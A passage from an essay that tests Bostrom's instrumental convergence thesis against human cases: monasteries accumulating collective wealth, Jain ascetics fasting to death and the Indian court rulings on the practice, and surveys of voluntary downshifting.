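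Bodhesako's answer to the practical difficulty is weaker. He points out that monks in the Buddha's time had to pay for ferries, and that the Buddha met such needs with narrow exceptions. But a monk who travels alone has nobody to handle money for him, so if he keeps the rule strictly he may have to stay where he is. Bodhesako would accept that restriction, since he doesn't think the teaching is for people whose main concern is comfort.

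*The Silk Chapter* treats a cheque made out to a monk as a notice that funds are available, so he may receive it and hand it to his steward but not cash it. A credit card isn't money either, but a monk who pays with one breaks the rule on barter.

Ethnographers have found both lax and strict practice. *Monks, Money, and Morality* (Cheung 2021) reviews a book of fieldwork with the same title. In one chapter of the book, Thomas Borchert interviews three monks in the Bangkok area who earn extra income from teaching or translating. They know that people criticise rich monks on Facebook, and they believe they are under surveillance. Three interviews are too few to show how many monks have such incomes, but they suggest that lay opinion still puts pressure on monks who take money.

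In another chapter, Prabhath Sirisena describes forest monks in Sri Lanka. He has gone on alms rounds and received gifts from people including the very poor. Councils of lay people handle the donations through arrangements that let the monks manage money they don't own. Sirisena found that the more seriously a monk takes his asceticism, the more money people donate to him.

Sirisena's finding is what we would expect if self-denial earns influence. In the experiments with American readers, by contrast, they trusted a Muslim student no more when his diet was harder to keep. Sri Lankan donors may respond to strictness because they expect more merit from giving to a stricter monk, whereas the American readers expected nothing from the student. Sirisena's finding comes from one community that he knew from the inside, and it doesn't show that the monks became strict to attract donations. Some of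 them may find the money a nuisance, but they can't discourage donors by being more austere.

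## Whether wealth that members refuse gathers in their institutions

If austerity attracts donations that no monk may own, they usually go to the monastery. Most orders let the community own property that its members can't, and these collective holdings made some monasteries the largest landowners in their area.

If the wealth that members refuse gathers in their institutions, ascetics could be a smaller exception to instrumental convergence than they seem. When forty people give up wealth but the group they form pursues it, the exception covers the individuals but not the group. However, a group can also grow rich without anyone pursuing wealth.

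### How poor people make a rich house

Suppose an abbey has land worth £1,000, which yields £50 a year. The monks eat little and do much of the work themselves, so they live on £40 and buy more land with the other £10. The estate then grows by 1% a year. If they keep saving a fifth of their income for 200 years, the estate grows to about 7.3 times its original size (1.01²⁰⁰). If neighbours also leave them land worth 0.5% of the estate each year, it grows to about 20 times its original size.

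A thrifty family could save just as much, but it has to provide for daughters and younger sons. If it loses a fifth of its land this way every 25 years, after 200 years it has only about 1.2 times what it started with (7.3 × 0.8⁸). Celibate monks have no children. Church law also made it hard to sell an abbey's land, so a foolish abbot could do less damage than a foolish heir. Rulers worried about land that never came back onto the market. In 1279 Edward I of England banned gifts of land to religious houses, but his government was soon selling exemptions.

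The sociologist Max Weber famously argued in *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism* (1905) that Puritans who worked hard and disapproved of luxury had little to do with their profits except invest them. He called this an "ascetic compulsion to save". He thought the same thing had happened in medieval monasteries, where asceticism kept producing the wealth that monks had renounced. Either nobles took over that wealth or it weakened the monks' discipline until somebody had to reform the monastery.

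Weber quotes John Wesley, the founder of Methodism, who feared the same for his own followers. Wesley wrote that religion must produce "industry and frugality, and these cannot but produce riches", and that riches would then destroy the religion. He advised Methodists to earn and save all they could and then give all they could.

Hard work and low consumption explain why an abbey has a surplus, but somebody still has to decide to buy land with it. If the monks in the example followed Wesley's advice and gave their spare £10 to the poor every year, the estate wouldn't grow.

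### Cistercians and the survey of 1535

The Cistercians tried to avoid this cycle. Their founders left a Benedictine abbey in 1098 to follow Benedict's Rule strictly. *Pre-Reformation Roots of the Protestant Ethic* (Andersen, Bentzen and colleagues, 2015) reports that the order's early statutes required monks to live from their own labour, crops and flocks. The monks could not live off other people's work as monasteries usually did, by owning parish churches, mills, ovens or dependent peasants, or by taking tithes.

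The restrictions pushed the Cistercians into farming for themselves, which they did very successfully. They consolidated their land into compact farms, staffed them with lay brothers and hired workers, and used water power to grind grain and finish cloth. Fountains Abbey in Yorkshire began in 1132 with thirteen monks in a wild valley, and they nearly gave up in the first few years. By 1535 it had a net income of about £1,100 a year, more than any other Cistercian house in England. The order's general chapter had repeatedly banned abbeys from buying more land, but the bans didn't last.

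Andersen and colleagues tested whether Cistercian habits of work and thrift spread to the monks' neighbours. They used population growth as a stand-in for productivity, because before modern birth rates a more productive county could support more people. Between 1377 and 1801, the population of counties with at least one Cistercian monastery grew about 0.1 percentage points a year faster, a large difference given the average of 0.16%. They found no such effect for the Benedictines.

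The monks might have chosen places that were already likely to grow. Andersen and colleagues address this by using the location of royal forests, which attracted Cistercians but, they argue, shouldn't otherwise have made a county grow faster, after controlling for how much of it was forest. Even if they are right, the study measures county populations, so it supports Weber on thrift and growth but doesn't show how abbeys got rich. Most of the difference also appeared after Henry VIII had closed the monasteries. In 1600, counties with Cistercians had about 32 people per square kilometre and those without had about 31. By 1801, the figures were 64 and 53.

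The best evidence on the wealth of English abbeys is the survey of church income that Henry VIII ordered in 1535. The historian Alexander Savine used it to estimate the monasteries' net income at about £136,000 a year, probably more than the king's ordinary revenue. The two richest houses, Westminster and Glastonbury, each had more than twice as much as Fountains, a Cistercian abbey. Both were Benedictine, and kings had been giving them land since before the Norman Conquest. Gifts and age seem to have mattered more to monastic wealth than work and thrift, which would have favoured the Cistercians.

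Savine also calculated that the monasteries spent less than 3% of their income on alms. The survey counted only alms that founders had made compulsory, so the true share was higher, but most houses are very unlikely to have followed anything like Wesley's advice.

### Lending at interest in India and China

European monks often grew rich despite their founders' rules, while some Indian monks made acquiring wealth part of their rules. *The Business Model of a Buddhist Monasticism* (Schopen, 2019) describes the code of the Mūlasarvāstivāda, a Buddhist school of northern India. Under this code, the monastery is a legal person that owns land and is supposed to generate wealth.

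The code includes a story about how this began. King Pradyota offers his kingdom to a monk named Mahākātyāyana, who replies that the Buddha has forbidden monks to rule. The king then offers him anything he desires, which he also refuses, and finally the "means of subsistence". Mahākātyāyana consults the Buddha, who is far away, through supernatural sight and hearing. The Buddha allows monks to accept villages, fields, oxen, buffalo, goats and sheep "for the Community, but not for an individual". Schopen suspects from the roundabout wording and the odd way the ruling arrives that the writers felt some unease. By the end of the seventh century, the great monastery at Nālandā had more than two hundred villages.

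*Doing business for the Lord* (Schopen, 1994) translates in full another story, which explains why monks lend money. Some donors notice that the monasteries they built are already falling down and worry about what will happen after they die, so they give the monks permanent funds for repairs. The monks lock the money in a storeroom, do no repairs, and explain that they have no money, because they mustn't use up a permanent fund. The donors point out that they could have left the money idle at home. The Buddha then rules that the monks must lend it at interest.

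The monks first lend to the donors, which causes quarrels. They then try rich borrowers, who use their connections to avoid repaying, and poor ones, who can't repay. Finally, the Buddha requires a pledge worth twice the loan and a written contract with a seal and witnesses. Schopen doesn't claim that the story happened. But whoever wrote it had thought hard about how to protect capital, so it is hard to describe the wealth as piling up by accident.

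In these stories, monasteries own property to benefit their donors. A donor keeps earning merit for as long as good monks use the building he gave, so the building needs to last. A monk's rule against owning money concerns his own conduct. But a monastery that promises to maintain a building for donors who have died has a goal with no end date, so it has the same reasons to secure resources that Bostrom describes for other agents with long-term goals. European abbeys took on similar obligations when they accepted land in return for perpetual prayers.

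Chinese monasteries built up permanent funds of this kind on a much larger scale. The historian Jacques Gernet described the most famous, the Inexhaustible Treasury, at a monastery in the Tang capital, Chang'an. In the seventh century, donors brought it huge quantities of money and silk, which the monks lent out or spent on temple repairs, offerings and help for the poor. The Association for Asian Studies' *Entrepreneurship in Asia* reports Gernet's suggestion that Chinese temples also lent to well-off people who wanted cash and whom the monks could trust to repay.

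In a Chinese tale, Pei Xuanzhi worked so blamelessly at the Chang'an monastery for over ten years that the monks had him guard the treasury. He stole a great deal of gold and left a poem comparing his appointment to putting a wolf in charge of sheep. An emperor closed the treasury in the early eighth century.

The anthropologist Bernard Cohn described how the Gosains of northern India, Hindu ascetics devoted to Shiva, traded in silk, cloth and jewels along pilgrimage routes in the eighteenth century and became important moneylenders and property owners in Benares and Mirzapur. They handled money freely, so a rule against private wealth can't be what made them rich. But their order could still have helped them build wealth, because a Gosain passed his capital to a disciple instead of dividing it among sons, and the order gave him trusted contacts in distant towns.

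### Communities that stayed poor

Many religious houses never got rich. In 1536, when Parliament closed English monasteries with incomes below £200 a year, several hundred houses were under that limit, including most nunneries. A convent of twelve women with £40 a year may have had no surplus to invest, however simply they lived. The English friaries had little besides their buildings.

Some communities deliberately stayed poor by putting the group under the same restrictions as its members. Clare's sisters did this, and the twelfth-century monks of Grandmont, in central France, went further in some ways. Their rule forbade them to have churches, rents, livestock or any land outside their enclosure. It put lay brothers in charge of all practical business so that the monks were free to pray. In the 1180s the lay brothers used that control to drive out the head of the order. Popes later let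 Grandmont own more.

Teresa of Ávila founded a convent without an endowment in 1562, and the city council went to court because it feared having to feed the nuns, but she held out. Six years later she accepted an endowment for a convent in Malagón, because the town was too small to support the sisters by alms. She accepted the income so that the convent could exist, not because she had started to care about wealth.

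Reform movements also gave up property, but usually by leaving the institution that owned it. The founders of the Cistercian order left their old abbey and its land, and the monks who started Fountains left a rich abbey in York. Both old abbeys kept their estates and carried on. Such reforms show that some monks cared more about poverty than about their institution's wealth, but they did not make the old institution any poorer.

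### Who controls what nobody owns

Somebody has to manage collective holdings, and Benedict left that power almost entirely to the abbot. Later Benedictines added stronger controls. Emil Inauen, Katja Rost, Margit Osterloh and Bruno Frey (2010) studied the Benedictine abbeys of Bavaria, Baden-Württemberg and German-speaking Switzerland, including those that had closed. On average the abbeys lasted almost 500 years, and only about a quarter closed because of bad management or other internal failures. The researchers attribute this record to the monks' right to elect their abbot, their say in major decisions, and regular inspections by visitors from other abbeys.

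The study includes abbeys that failed, so its findings aren't based only on survivors. It is harder to tell how much the controls helped abbeys survive, since land that was hard to sell would also have kept an abbey going. But the controls suggest that monks expected an abbot who owned nothing to be tempted by the abbey's property.

Temples in Thailand show what can happen when outside checks are weak. A Thai temple is a legal person, and its abbot acts for it. Donations to the country's temples exceed 100 billion baht (about $3 billion) a year, by one academic estimate. In May 2025 police arrested the abbot of Wat Rai Khing, a well-known temple near Bangkok, and accused him of taking more than 300 million baht from its accounts, much of it for online gambling. In July they arrested a woman accused of seducing and blackmailing senior monks. They said about 385 million baht had passed through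 her accounts in three years, and investigated whether some of it was temple money. In August they arrested the abbot of a temple famous for looking after people with AIDS, over the use of donations.

The authorities responded by tightening the rules on temple finances. A temple may keep no more than 100,000 baht in cash and must deposit the rest in a bank account in its own name and keep proper accounts. These rules make it harder for an abbot to treat the temple's money as his own, but they don't stop the temple from getting richer.

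If the police are right about Wat Rai Khing, one man took money from the temple, and its wealth did not lead the temple itself to seek more. That fits the view that vows restrain the desire for wealth without removing it. It also counts against treating everything a rich monastery's leaders do as the institution's pursuit of its goals.

### Choice or survival

Rich monasteries could be common even if no monastery tried to get rich. In a hypothetical group of 100 new houses, half happen to build up reserves. Every 25 years, fires and bad harvests close 10% of the houses without reserves and 2% of those with them. After 200 years, about 22 houses without reserves and 43 with them are left, so two-thirds of the surviving houses are rich. A historian who studied only the survivors might conclude that monasteries seek wealth, when in fact more of the poor ones had closed.

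Something like this must have happened, because poor houses did close and leave few records. But wealth also attracts rulers who want it. In China, Emperor Wuzong destroyed temples and forced monks and nuns back into lay life in the 840s. *Clash and Collapse*, an article on the legal side of the suppression, notes that it was the only one of China's four persecutions of Buddhism to cover the whole empire. Scholars disagree about Wuzong's motives, but his complaints included the monasteries' land and tax exemptions. Henry VIII closed the poorer English monasteries first, but within four years he had taken the rich ones too. Reserves can pay for repairs, but they protect a monastery less well against a king, so survival alone probably doesn't explain why so many became rich.

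There is also direct evidence that members chose to gather wealth for their institutions. Cistercian abbots kept buying land after their order told them to stop. Indian monks worked out what security to demand for a loan. Teresa would have preferred to do without an endowment, but she accepted one when she saw no other way to keep a convent open. They were seeking resources for a community whose work had no natural end, and most could do so without breaking any rule about their own property.

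So the people who run many of these institutions do feel a pull towards wealth as a means to their goals. Institutions that gathered wealth were also more likely to survive, which makes the pattern look more universal than it was. The pull acts most strongly where a rule binds each member but not the group. Clare's sisters and the early monks of Grandmont bound the group as well, and both had to deal with popes who thought a community ought to have something to live on.

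## Whether a goal can override self-preservation: the Jain fast to death

A Jain monk lives on even less than Clare's sisters did. He has no permanent home, keeps no food overnight and, in the Digambara branch, wears no clothes. Jainism also has a vow for giving up the body. In *sallekhana*, which the Śvetāmbara branch usually calls *santhara*, a person who is close to death, or can no longer live by his vows, stops eating and spends his last days in confession and meditation.

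Self-preservation is the first of the five means on Bostrom's list, and the one that most people also want for its own sake. So a person who dies for a lifelong goal looks like a stronger exception to instrumental convergence than one who turns down money.

### Karma and the last possession

Jains believe that every soul is perfect and blissful by nature, but that passions such as anger, greed and attachment draw in karma, which causes the soul to be reborn repeatedly. The final goal is liberation, in which the soul has no body and is never born again. According to *The Jain Tradition*, The Ethics of Suicide's introduction to the main texts, the last moments of a life matter a great deal because they help determine the next birth.

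The vow of non-possession follows from this. The *Tattvartha Sutra*, a summary of doctrine that both branches accept, defines possession as attachment, so a monk who gives away a bowl and then misses it still possesses it. Lay Jains take a milder vow and choose their own limit on what they will own. In one old story, a rich layman called Ananda sets the limit at the fortune he already has. He later withdraws from his wealth in stages and finally fasts to death.

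The two branches disagree about how much a monk must give up. Digambaras argue that a monk with a robe has to wash it, mend it and worry about thieves, so he can't be free of attachment to it. Śvetāmbaras reply that his body needs far more care than a robe, yet nobody thinks he breaks his vow by keeping it. Both sides therefore treat the body as a possession that a monk may keep only while he isn't attached to it. The Rajasthan High Court's *Nikhil Soni V/s Union of India & ors* (2015) quotes Jains defending the fast in court, who compared it to "shifting to one's own house from a rental house".

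Jains believe that keeping a body alive also does harm, because eating destroys plants and tiny organisms, which they count as living beings. A monk who cared only about causing as little harm as possible in this life would stop eating as soon as he was ordained. Jains reject that conclusion because they think a soul can reach liberation only from a human birth, and human births are rare.

### Who may take the vow

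The conditions usually cited for the fast come from Samantabhadra, an early Digambara monk, who allowed it in an unavoidable calamity, a severe famine, old age or an incurable disease. Monks, nuns and lay people may all take the vow. Today most of those who ask to take it are terminally ill, but monks and nuns have also received permission when they went blind or could no longer walk to collect alms.

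A person needs the approval of a spiritual teacher to begin the fast. The teacher has to judge whether the person has the necessary discipline and is not supposed to agree lightly. Traditionally, a monk prepared for twelve years. The person fasting also asks forgiveness of everyone he has wronged and forgives those who have wronged him.

Five faults spoil the vow. The person may not wish to live longer, wish to die sooner, dwell on his affection for friends, dwell on past pleasures, or hope for pleasures in a future life. (Some lists also include wishing for a particular rebirth.)

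The second fault is wishing for death, even though a believer who expects this way of dying to help free the soul would seem to have every reason to look forward to it. The wish is itself a passion, so it would attract the karma that the fast is meant to keep away. In Bostrom's terms, a person who avoids all five faults must act on a reason while feeling no drive toward living or dying.

Press reports usually estimate that about 200 Jains a year fast to death, though some put the number at about 300. Neither number comes from a register. The director of a research institute in Ahmedabad put the average at about 240, but added that most cases go unrecorded. One count found 350 recorded deaths between 1993 and 2003, or about 32 a year, so even the lower estimate can be right only if about five deaths in six go unrecorded. India has about 4.5 million Jains. If they die at roughly the national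 rate of 7 per thousand, about 31,000 die each year, and 300 would be just under 1% of them. The great majority of people who share these beliefs keep eating, including most of those who are old or ill.

### The merchant and his storehouse

Pujyapada, a Digambara monk who wrote a commentary on the *Tattvartha Sutra* in about the sixth century, compared the fast to what a merchant does when his storehouse is in danger. The merchant tries to save the building, but if he can't, he saves the goods. Pujyapada argued that a person should likewise protect his body by any honest means his vows allow, because the body holds those vows, but should save the vows when he can no longer save the body.

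This account treats survival as instrumentally valuable, and it is about fourteen centuries older than Bostrom's. A storehouse is valuable because of the goods it holds, so a merchant would be wrong to let the goods burn in order to save the building.

On this account, survival stops being useful to a monk when he becomes too likely to break his vows. Suppose, to use invented figures, that he wears away 10 units of karma in a year in which he keeps his vows and gathers 30 in a year in which he breaks them. While he is healthy, he has a 95% chance of keeping them, so another year of life leaves him better off by 8 on average (0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 30). If he goes blind, he can't see the insects under his feet or in his food, so his chance of keeping the vow of non-harm might fall to 50%. Another year would then leave him worse off by 10 on average. Survival helps him only while his chance of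 keeping his vows is above 75%.

He also risks waiting too long. Suppose a calm and conscious death would wear away 20 units, but each year there is a 10% chance that he dies suddenly or becomes too confused to manage it. He then loses an average of 2 units for each year he waits, and the point at which another year stops being worthwhile rises from 75% to 80%. A believer may therefore have a reason to begin a little before his body fails completely. A teacher who can refuse permission provides some protection against beginning much too early.

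The best-known modern case, that of the revered Digambara teacher Shantisagara, fits this account. He took the vow in 1955, when his eyesight was failing and he could no longer walk without help. The early rules fit it too. In the *Acaranga Sutra*, the oldest Śvetāmbara text on monastic conduct, a monk who falls ill while eating little to prepare for the fast should "again take food" (Jacobi's translation, *Jaina Sutras, Part II*, 1884).

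Jain tradition also tells a story about Samantabhadra himself. He developed a disease that made him constantly hungry, but as a monk he could eat only once a day. He asked his teacher for permission to fast to death. The teacher refused because he expected Samantabhadra to do a great deal for Jainism, and told him to leave the monastic life, eat until he was cured and then take his vows again. Samantabhadra recovered, returned and wrote the verse that sets out the conditions for the fast. The story may well be legend, but the people who passed it on thought a teacher was right to tell a monk to break his vows for a time to stay alive and be useful.

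In all these cases, survival is a means to a goal, and people give it up when it stops serving that goal, as the thesis predicts. Bostrom's agent that wants 32 paperclips can always use another year, but a blind monk can do harm by living another year. His goal reaches as far into the future as the paperclip maker's, so a long-term goal gives an agent a reason to stay alive only if its survival helps achieve the goal.

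The same point applies to a monk whose only aim is never to break his vow. Every extra year would bring a risk of breaking it, so an early death would best protect his record. He has a reason to live only if years of keeping the vow count for something, as they do for Jains, who think that such years wear away karma.

### What a Jain expects to survive

A Jain who fasts to death believes his soul will live on, usually in another body, since most Jains hold that nobody in our part of the universe can reach liberation directly in the present age. The lawyers' comparison of the body to a rented house also suggests that he is giving up something he holds and will survive its loss, as a tenant does. If so, the fast is weaker evidence than it seems that a person will accept ceasing to exist for a goal.

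However, the survival he expects isn't much like the kind that matters to instrumental convergence. His next self normally won't remember his vows, may not be a Jain and could be an animal. An agent that wanted to keep working on its goal would find this a poor substitute for staying alive. He accepts it because he thinks the soul carries its karma into the next life, so the work he has done so far isn't lost. A liberated soul has no body, belongings or further tasks, so nothing could be useful to it, whereas an agent that wants to keep improving the world can always use more time.

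We can't tell from these cases whether people will die for a goal without expecting to live on, because the people in them believe in an afterlife. Some people who don't believe in one have died for their children or their comrades. Those deaths also fit the view that survival is a means, valuable only when it serves a person's goals, because the people who died thought their deaths would help what they cared about.

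### Cases that do not fit

Kela Devi of Jaipur began the fast in 2006, when she was 93. NDTV's *Santhara Debate Gathers Steam* (2006) describes her as "perfectly healthy" at the time. Her age satisfies Samantabhadra's verse, which lists old age as a separate ground for the fast. But if the report is right, her body faced no immediate threat like the fire in Pujyapada's storehouse analogy. She may have been guarding against a sudden death or a loss of clarity, which are real risks at 93. Or she may have thought that her life was complete, in which case she gave up survival while it could still have served her goal.

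The motives of some royal converts are also uncertain. Pillars at Shravanabelgola, a pilgrimage site in southern India, commemorate King Marasimha and Indra, who fasted to death in about 974 and in 982 respectively. Marasimha had supported Indra's claim to the Rashtrakuta throne, but a rival had overthrown the dynasty in 973. Memorials to holy deaths don't record despair, so we can't tell whether defeat influenced their decisions.

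A rule about monks is harder to reconcile with the merchant's reasoning. According to The Ethics of Suicide, the *Acaranga Sutra* appears to let a monk end his life by quicker means than fasting if he sees no other way to avoid breaking his vows. Later commentators applied this to monks who were about to be seduced. Such a monk might be young and healthy, and on the figures above, even if he lost 30 units by one lapse, he would gain 32 from four more years of faithful life (4 × 8), so he should live. The rule makes sense if a breach is far worse than that, or if the vow is a constraint that no later good can outweigh. If it is a constraint, the monk ranks keeping it above survival even when survival would still be useful. He is then a real exception to the claim that agents will pursue self-preservation, though not to the claim that it would help them.

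According to the text, this kind of death is better than breaking a vow but only postpones the final struggle for liberation. Jain tradition also contains the opposite answer, since Samantabhadra's teacher told a monk to break his vows and live.

### Pressure from family and neighbours

A fast to death is evidence about a person's goals only if that person chose it. Nikhil Soni, the Jaipur lawyer who brought the court case, claimed that families and neighbours don't let anyone go back on the vow, and that they sometimes tie people down and refuse them food when they ask for it. He also said that newspaper notices with photographs of a dead woman, Vimla Devi, raised her family's standing. The Rajasthan government replied that he had shown no evidence of force, and the court did not find that anyone had been coerced.

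People can be pressured without being tied down, though. A columnist in Open's *Death of a Child* had admired the practice but changed his mind. He worried that the admiration it brings might attract people who lack the will for it, and that anyone who begins in public will find it hard to stop. Women take the vow more often than men, perhaps partly because they live longer, but critics suspect that some are widows who feel they have become a burden.

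Defenders point out that a fast, unlike a sudden death, leaves time to reconsider. Hillman (2023), a scholar of religion and bioethics, stresses that Jain teaching requires a voluntary and autonomous decision and qualified assistance. Requiring the teacher's permission guards against haste, but less well against social pressure, because the teacher belongs to the same community and shares its admiration for such deaths. The teacher also assesses whether the person is spiritually ready, which does not establish whether a relative wants the person's property. Data on how many people begin and then stop, and how their neighbours treat them afterwards, would help show whether stopping is truly acceptable.

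### The child in Indore

In March 2025 a three-year-old girl in the city of Indore died after her parents had her take the vow. Doctors had diagnosed a brain tumour in January. She improved after surgery but then got worse and had trouble eating and drinking. In Free Press Journal's *Madhya Pradesh Tragedy* (2025), her father says he took her to a monk on the night of 21 March. The monk told the family that her end was near and advised the vow, and after some thought they agreed. She died within minutes after the rites ended. An organisation called the Golden Book of World Records later certified her as the youngest person to take the vow.

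News of her death caused an uproar in May, and the state's child rights commission took up the case. Pranshu Jain, a 23-year-old activist, then asked the Madhya Pradesh High Court to ban the vow for children and for people "of unsound mind". He argued that the vow requires the consent of the person taking it, according to The Week's *Impose ban on 'Santhara' vow for minors 'persons of unsound mind'* (2025). On 8 July the court ordered the parents, the state and national governments and the National Human Rights Commission to reply within four weeks, as The Week's *Death of 3-year-old girl due to 'Santhara'* (2025) reports.

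The petitioner's lawyer said that the vow resulted in her death. If the parents' account of the timing is right, the tumour almost certainly killed her, because starvation takes much longer than a few minutes. The objection about consent still holds. A child of three can't understand liberation, let alone prefer it to living, and a vow that depends on the absence of any wish to live or die means nothing if somebody else takes it for her. Her case is therefore evidence of what her parents and the monk believed, but not of whether a person's own goal can override self-preservation.

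### The Nikhil Soni case

Soni filed his petition in 2006, and the Rajasthan High Court decided it on 10 August 2015. He asked the court to treat the fast as attempted suicide, then punishable by up to a year in prison, and helping someone carry it out as abetting suicide, punishable by up to ten years. The state government sided with the Jains.

The judges agreed with Soni, for two reasons. The first was the right to life in Article 21 of India's constitution. In *Gian Kaur* (1996), the Supreme Court had held that this right doesn't include a right to die. The constitution also protects religious practice, but subject to public order, morality, health and other fundamental rights, including the right to life. The High Court concluded that no religious practice can include taking one's own life, "even in extraordinary circumstances".

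The court's other reason was that the fast wasn't essential to Jainism, and Indian courts protect only practices that are essential to a religion. The judges found nothing in the scriptures to show that the fast is the only way to liberation, and no evidence that most Jain ascetics had died this way. They ordered the state to stop the practice and to register complaints about it as criminal cases.

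The reasoning about essential practice is weak, because few practices in any religion would pass if each had to be the only way to salvation. The judges also wrote that there was no evidence Jains had practised the fast before or after the constitution came into force. But Soni himself had listed cases from 1993 to 2003 to show that it was common, and Shravanabelgola alone has 93 memorials to deaths by fasting, the earliest from about the sixth century.

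The argument from the right to life is stronger, but the High Court passed over a distinction made in *Gian Kaur*. The Supreme Court had said there that a person whose natural death is certain and already under way may have a right to die with dignity, because he would only be hastening it. The High Court treated everyone who takes the vow alike, although many of them, though not Kela Devi, fit that description.

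Jains protested across India, and the Supreme Court stayed the High Court's ruling on 31 August 2015, three weeks after it was issued. The practice has been able to continue since then. In June 2026 thousands of people came to see a monk begin the vow in Sangli district, and Ramakrishnan reported in *Jain Monk Kshapakraj Munishri Shrutasagarji Maharaj Begins 'Yam Sallekhana'* that the Supreme Court case was still pending.

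The criminal law has since changed. NDTV's *How Courts Deal With Hunger Strikes* notes that the Mental Healthcare Act 2017 effectively decriminalised attempted suicide from May 2018 by presuming that anyone who attempts it is under severe stress. That presumption is an awkward defence for Jains who fast to death, because their case rests on being calm. A new criminal code, in force since July 2024, dropped the general offence and kept only attempts meant to put pressure on a public servant. Abetting suicide is still a crime. If the Supreme Court upheld the ruling today, the person fasting would face little legal risk, but the teacher who gave permission and the relatives who sat with the person could go to prison.

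The Supreme Court has also gone further towards accepting a right to die with dignity, recognising it in 2018 and first applying its guidelines in March 2026, to a man who had been in a vegetative state for more than twelve years. Goel's *In a first, SC allows passive euthanasia for man in coma* reports that the judges counted tube feeding as medical treatment, which doctors may withdraw once two medical boards agree. It would be strange if doctors could stop feeding a man who can't express a choice, but a dying woman's family could go to prison for respecting her choice to stop eating. A defender of the High Court's ruling could answer that a meal isn't medical treatment, and that requiring two medical boards to agree is a better safeguard than relying on one monk's approval.

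### Whether the fast is suicide

The High Court's side argues that suicide is intentionally ending one's own life, and that a person who stops eating until she dies does this, since she knows what will happen and chooses it. On this view, the act is suicide even if her reasons are noble. Jacobi, who did not object to the practice, used the word "suicide" throughout his translation.

Jains answer that suicide is an act of passion. In their reply to the court, they described it as sudden and secret, done by violent means, such as a weapon, by someone trying to escape disgrace or pain. The fast is slow and public, and requires the person to have let go of such feelings. T. K. Tukol, a former judge whose book *Sallekhana Is Not Suicide* both the Jains and the state government relied on, also argued that not eating is an omission that injures nobody else.

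Most of these differences are about what suicide is usually like. Someone could plan his death for months, tell his family and feel calm, and most people would still call it suicide. If the definition of suicide includes passion, it rules out a calm suicide, and nobody else can check whether the person is free of passion. The point about omission doesn't settle much either, because a person can end his life by leaving something undone.

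The rule against wishing to die sooner gives the Jains a better argument, which depends on what the person would do if she unexpectedly recovered. A monk who would start eating again if his sight came back foresees and accepts death but doesn't aim at it, like a patient who refuses another round of chemotherapy. Pujyapada's merchant would stay in his storehouse if the fire went out. By this test, the fast in its classical form is closer to refusing treatment than to suicide. Kela Devi, if she was healthy, had nothing to recover from, and it is much harder to say what she was aiming at if not her own death.

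## Whether people who want less also seek fewer means: voluntary simplicity

Choosing to earn less is far more common than fasting to death or vowing to live without money. In *Downshifting in Britain*, Hamilton (2003) found that a quarter of Britons aged 30 to 59 had done so in the previous ten years. These people settle for less money than they could get, usually because they would rather have something else. Unlike a strict Buddhist monk, they don't object to having money.

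An agent that wants to cure malaria can always use more money, but someone who wants a small house and free afternoons might reach a point where more money wouldn't help her. If so, people could also avoid instrumental convergence by wanting little, which would be much easier than keeping a lifelong vow.

### From Gregg to downshifting

Richard Gregg, a follower of Gandhi's teachings, gave the idea its modern name in *Voluntary Simplicity* (1936). He defined simplicity as avoiding possessions that are irrelevant to the main purpose of one's life. By this definition, a violinist can live simply and own an expensive violin. Gregg writes that he once told Gandhi he could give up most things but not his books. Gandhi advised him to keep them, because a man who gives something up out of duty goes on wanting it. Benedict's monks, by contrast, had to give up their pens whether or not they still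 wanted them.

Gregg's examples of people who lived simply include Jesus, Gandhi and Lenin, as well as monastic orders and armies, which he credits with "great and prolonged influence on the world". Lenin lived plainly but ran a dictatorship; a person can want to consume very little and still want great power. Simplicity in Gregg's sense therefore limits only some of the means Bostrom had in mind.

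Elgin and Mitchell (1977) wrote *Voluntary Simplicity*, a social forecast based on the idea, for SRI International, a large think tank. *Voluntary Simplicity, Again* (2010), a blog post, lists the five values they found central to the movement: material simplicity, human scale, self-determination, ecological awareness and personal growth. Self-determination means having more control over one's life, which is itself a kind of power. Elgin and Mitchell thought that up to 60 million American adults might live this way by 2000 and that another 60 million might do so in part, which together would have been more than half the adults in the country.

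In 1998 the sociologist Amitai Etzioni divided simplifiers into three groups. Downshifters are well-off people who give up some luxuries but otherwise live much as before. Strong simplifiers leave high-paid jobs in law or banking and live on much less. Members of the simple living movement rearrange their whole lives around a philosophy, often in a small town or on a farm.

Hamilton objects that this classification assumes everyone who simplifies started out rich. He instead defines a downshifter by behaviour, as someone who voluntarily makes a long-term change that involves earning significantly less and consuming less.

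### How many people downshift

Hamilton's figure comes from telephone interviews in October 2003 with 1,136 people, who were asked whether in the last ten years they had "voluntarily made a long-term change" in their lifestyle, other than planned retirement, that led them to earn less. Hamilton then excluded people who had started a business, refused a promotion or taken time off to look after a baby, which lowered the figure from 30% to 25%.

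Hamilton and Mail (2003), in *Downshifting in Australia*, had asked 981 Australians of the same ages the same question a year earlier, and 39% said yes. When they removed the same groups, along with people who had gone back to study or who wanted more financial independence, the share fell to 23%. The British figure of 25% includes returning students and people seeking financial independence, who make up about 16% of the British downshifters if the two groups don't overlap. Without them, the British figure would be about 21%.

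American figures vary much more. The Harwood Group surveyed 800 people for *Yearning for Balance* (1995) and found that 28% had chosen to make changes in the last five years that reduced their income. The economist Juliet Schor, who wrote that part of the survey, counts early retirement and staying at home with children among the changes (*Schor Featured on NPR Show*, The Harvard Crimson). She reports in *Less Work More Living* (Common Dreams, 2011) that her own survey in 1996 found 19% and a poll in 2004 found 48%.

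The surveys' estimates of downshifting probably differ because the surveys prompted people to count different things. Schor sees signs of a cultural shift towards shorter hours, but it is hard to believe that the share of downshifters fell by a third in a year and then more than doubled. Sampling error can't explain the jump either, since New Dream's *New American Dream Survey Report 2004* (2004) gives a margin of only 2.7 percentage points for its poll of 1,269 adults.

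A later poll shows how much wording matters. In New Dream's *New American Dream Survey 2014* (2014), 54% of Americans agreed that they would give up a day's pay each week for a day off with family and friends. When the same people chose between working less for less money, working the same, and working more for more money, 18% chose to work less and 35% chose to work more. The first question included family and friends and offered no alternative.

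These polls are too old to give a current share, and the main question doesn't quite measure whether people want less. A man who leaves his job to look after his sick mother has chosen to earn less, but he may want money as much as ever.

It is also unclear how long the changes last. If people downshifted at a steady rate and never went back, about 10% of the changes from the last ten years would fall in the most recent year, but in Britain 27% did. Hamilton attributes this to downshifting becoming more popular, but some people who had downshifted years earlier may also have returned to full-time work and no longer thought of the change as long-term.

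### Trading money for time

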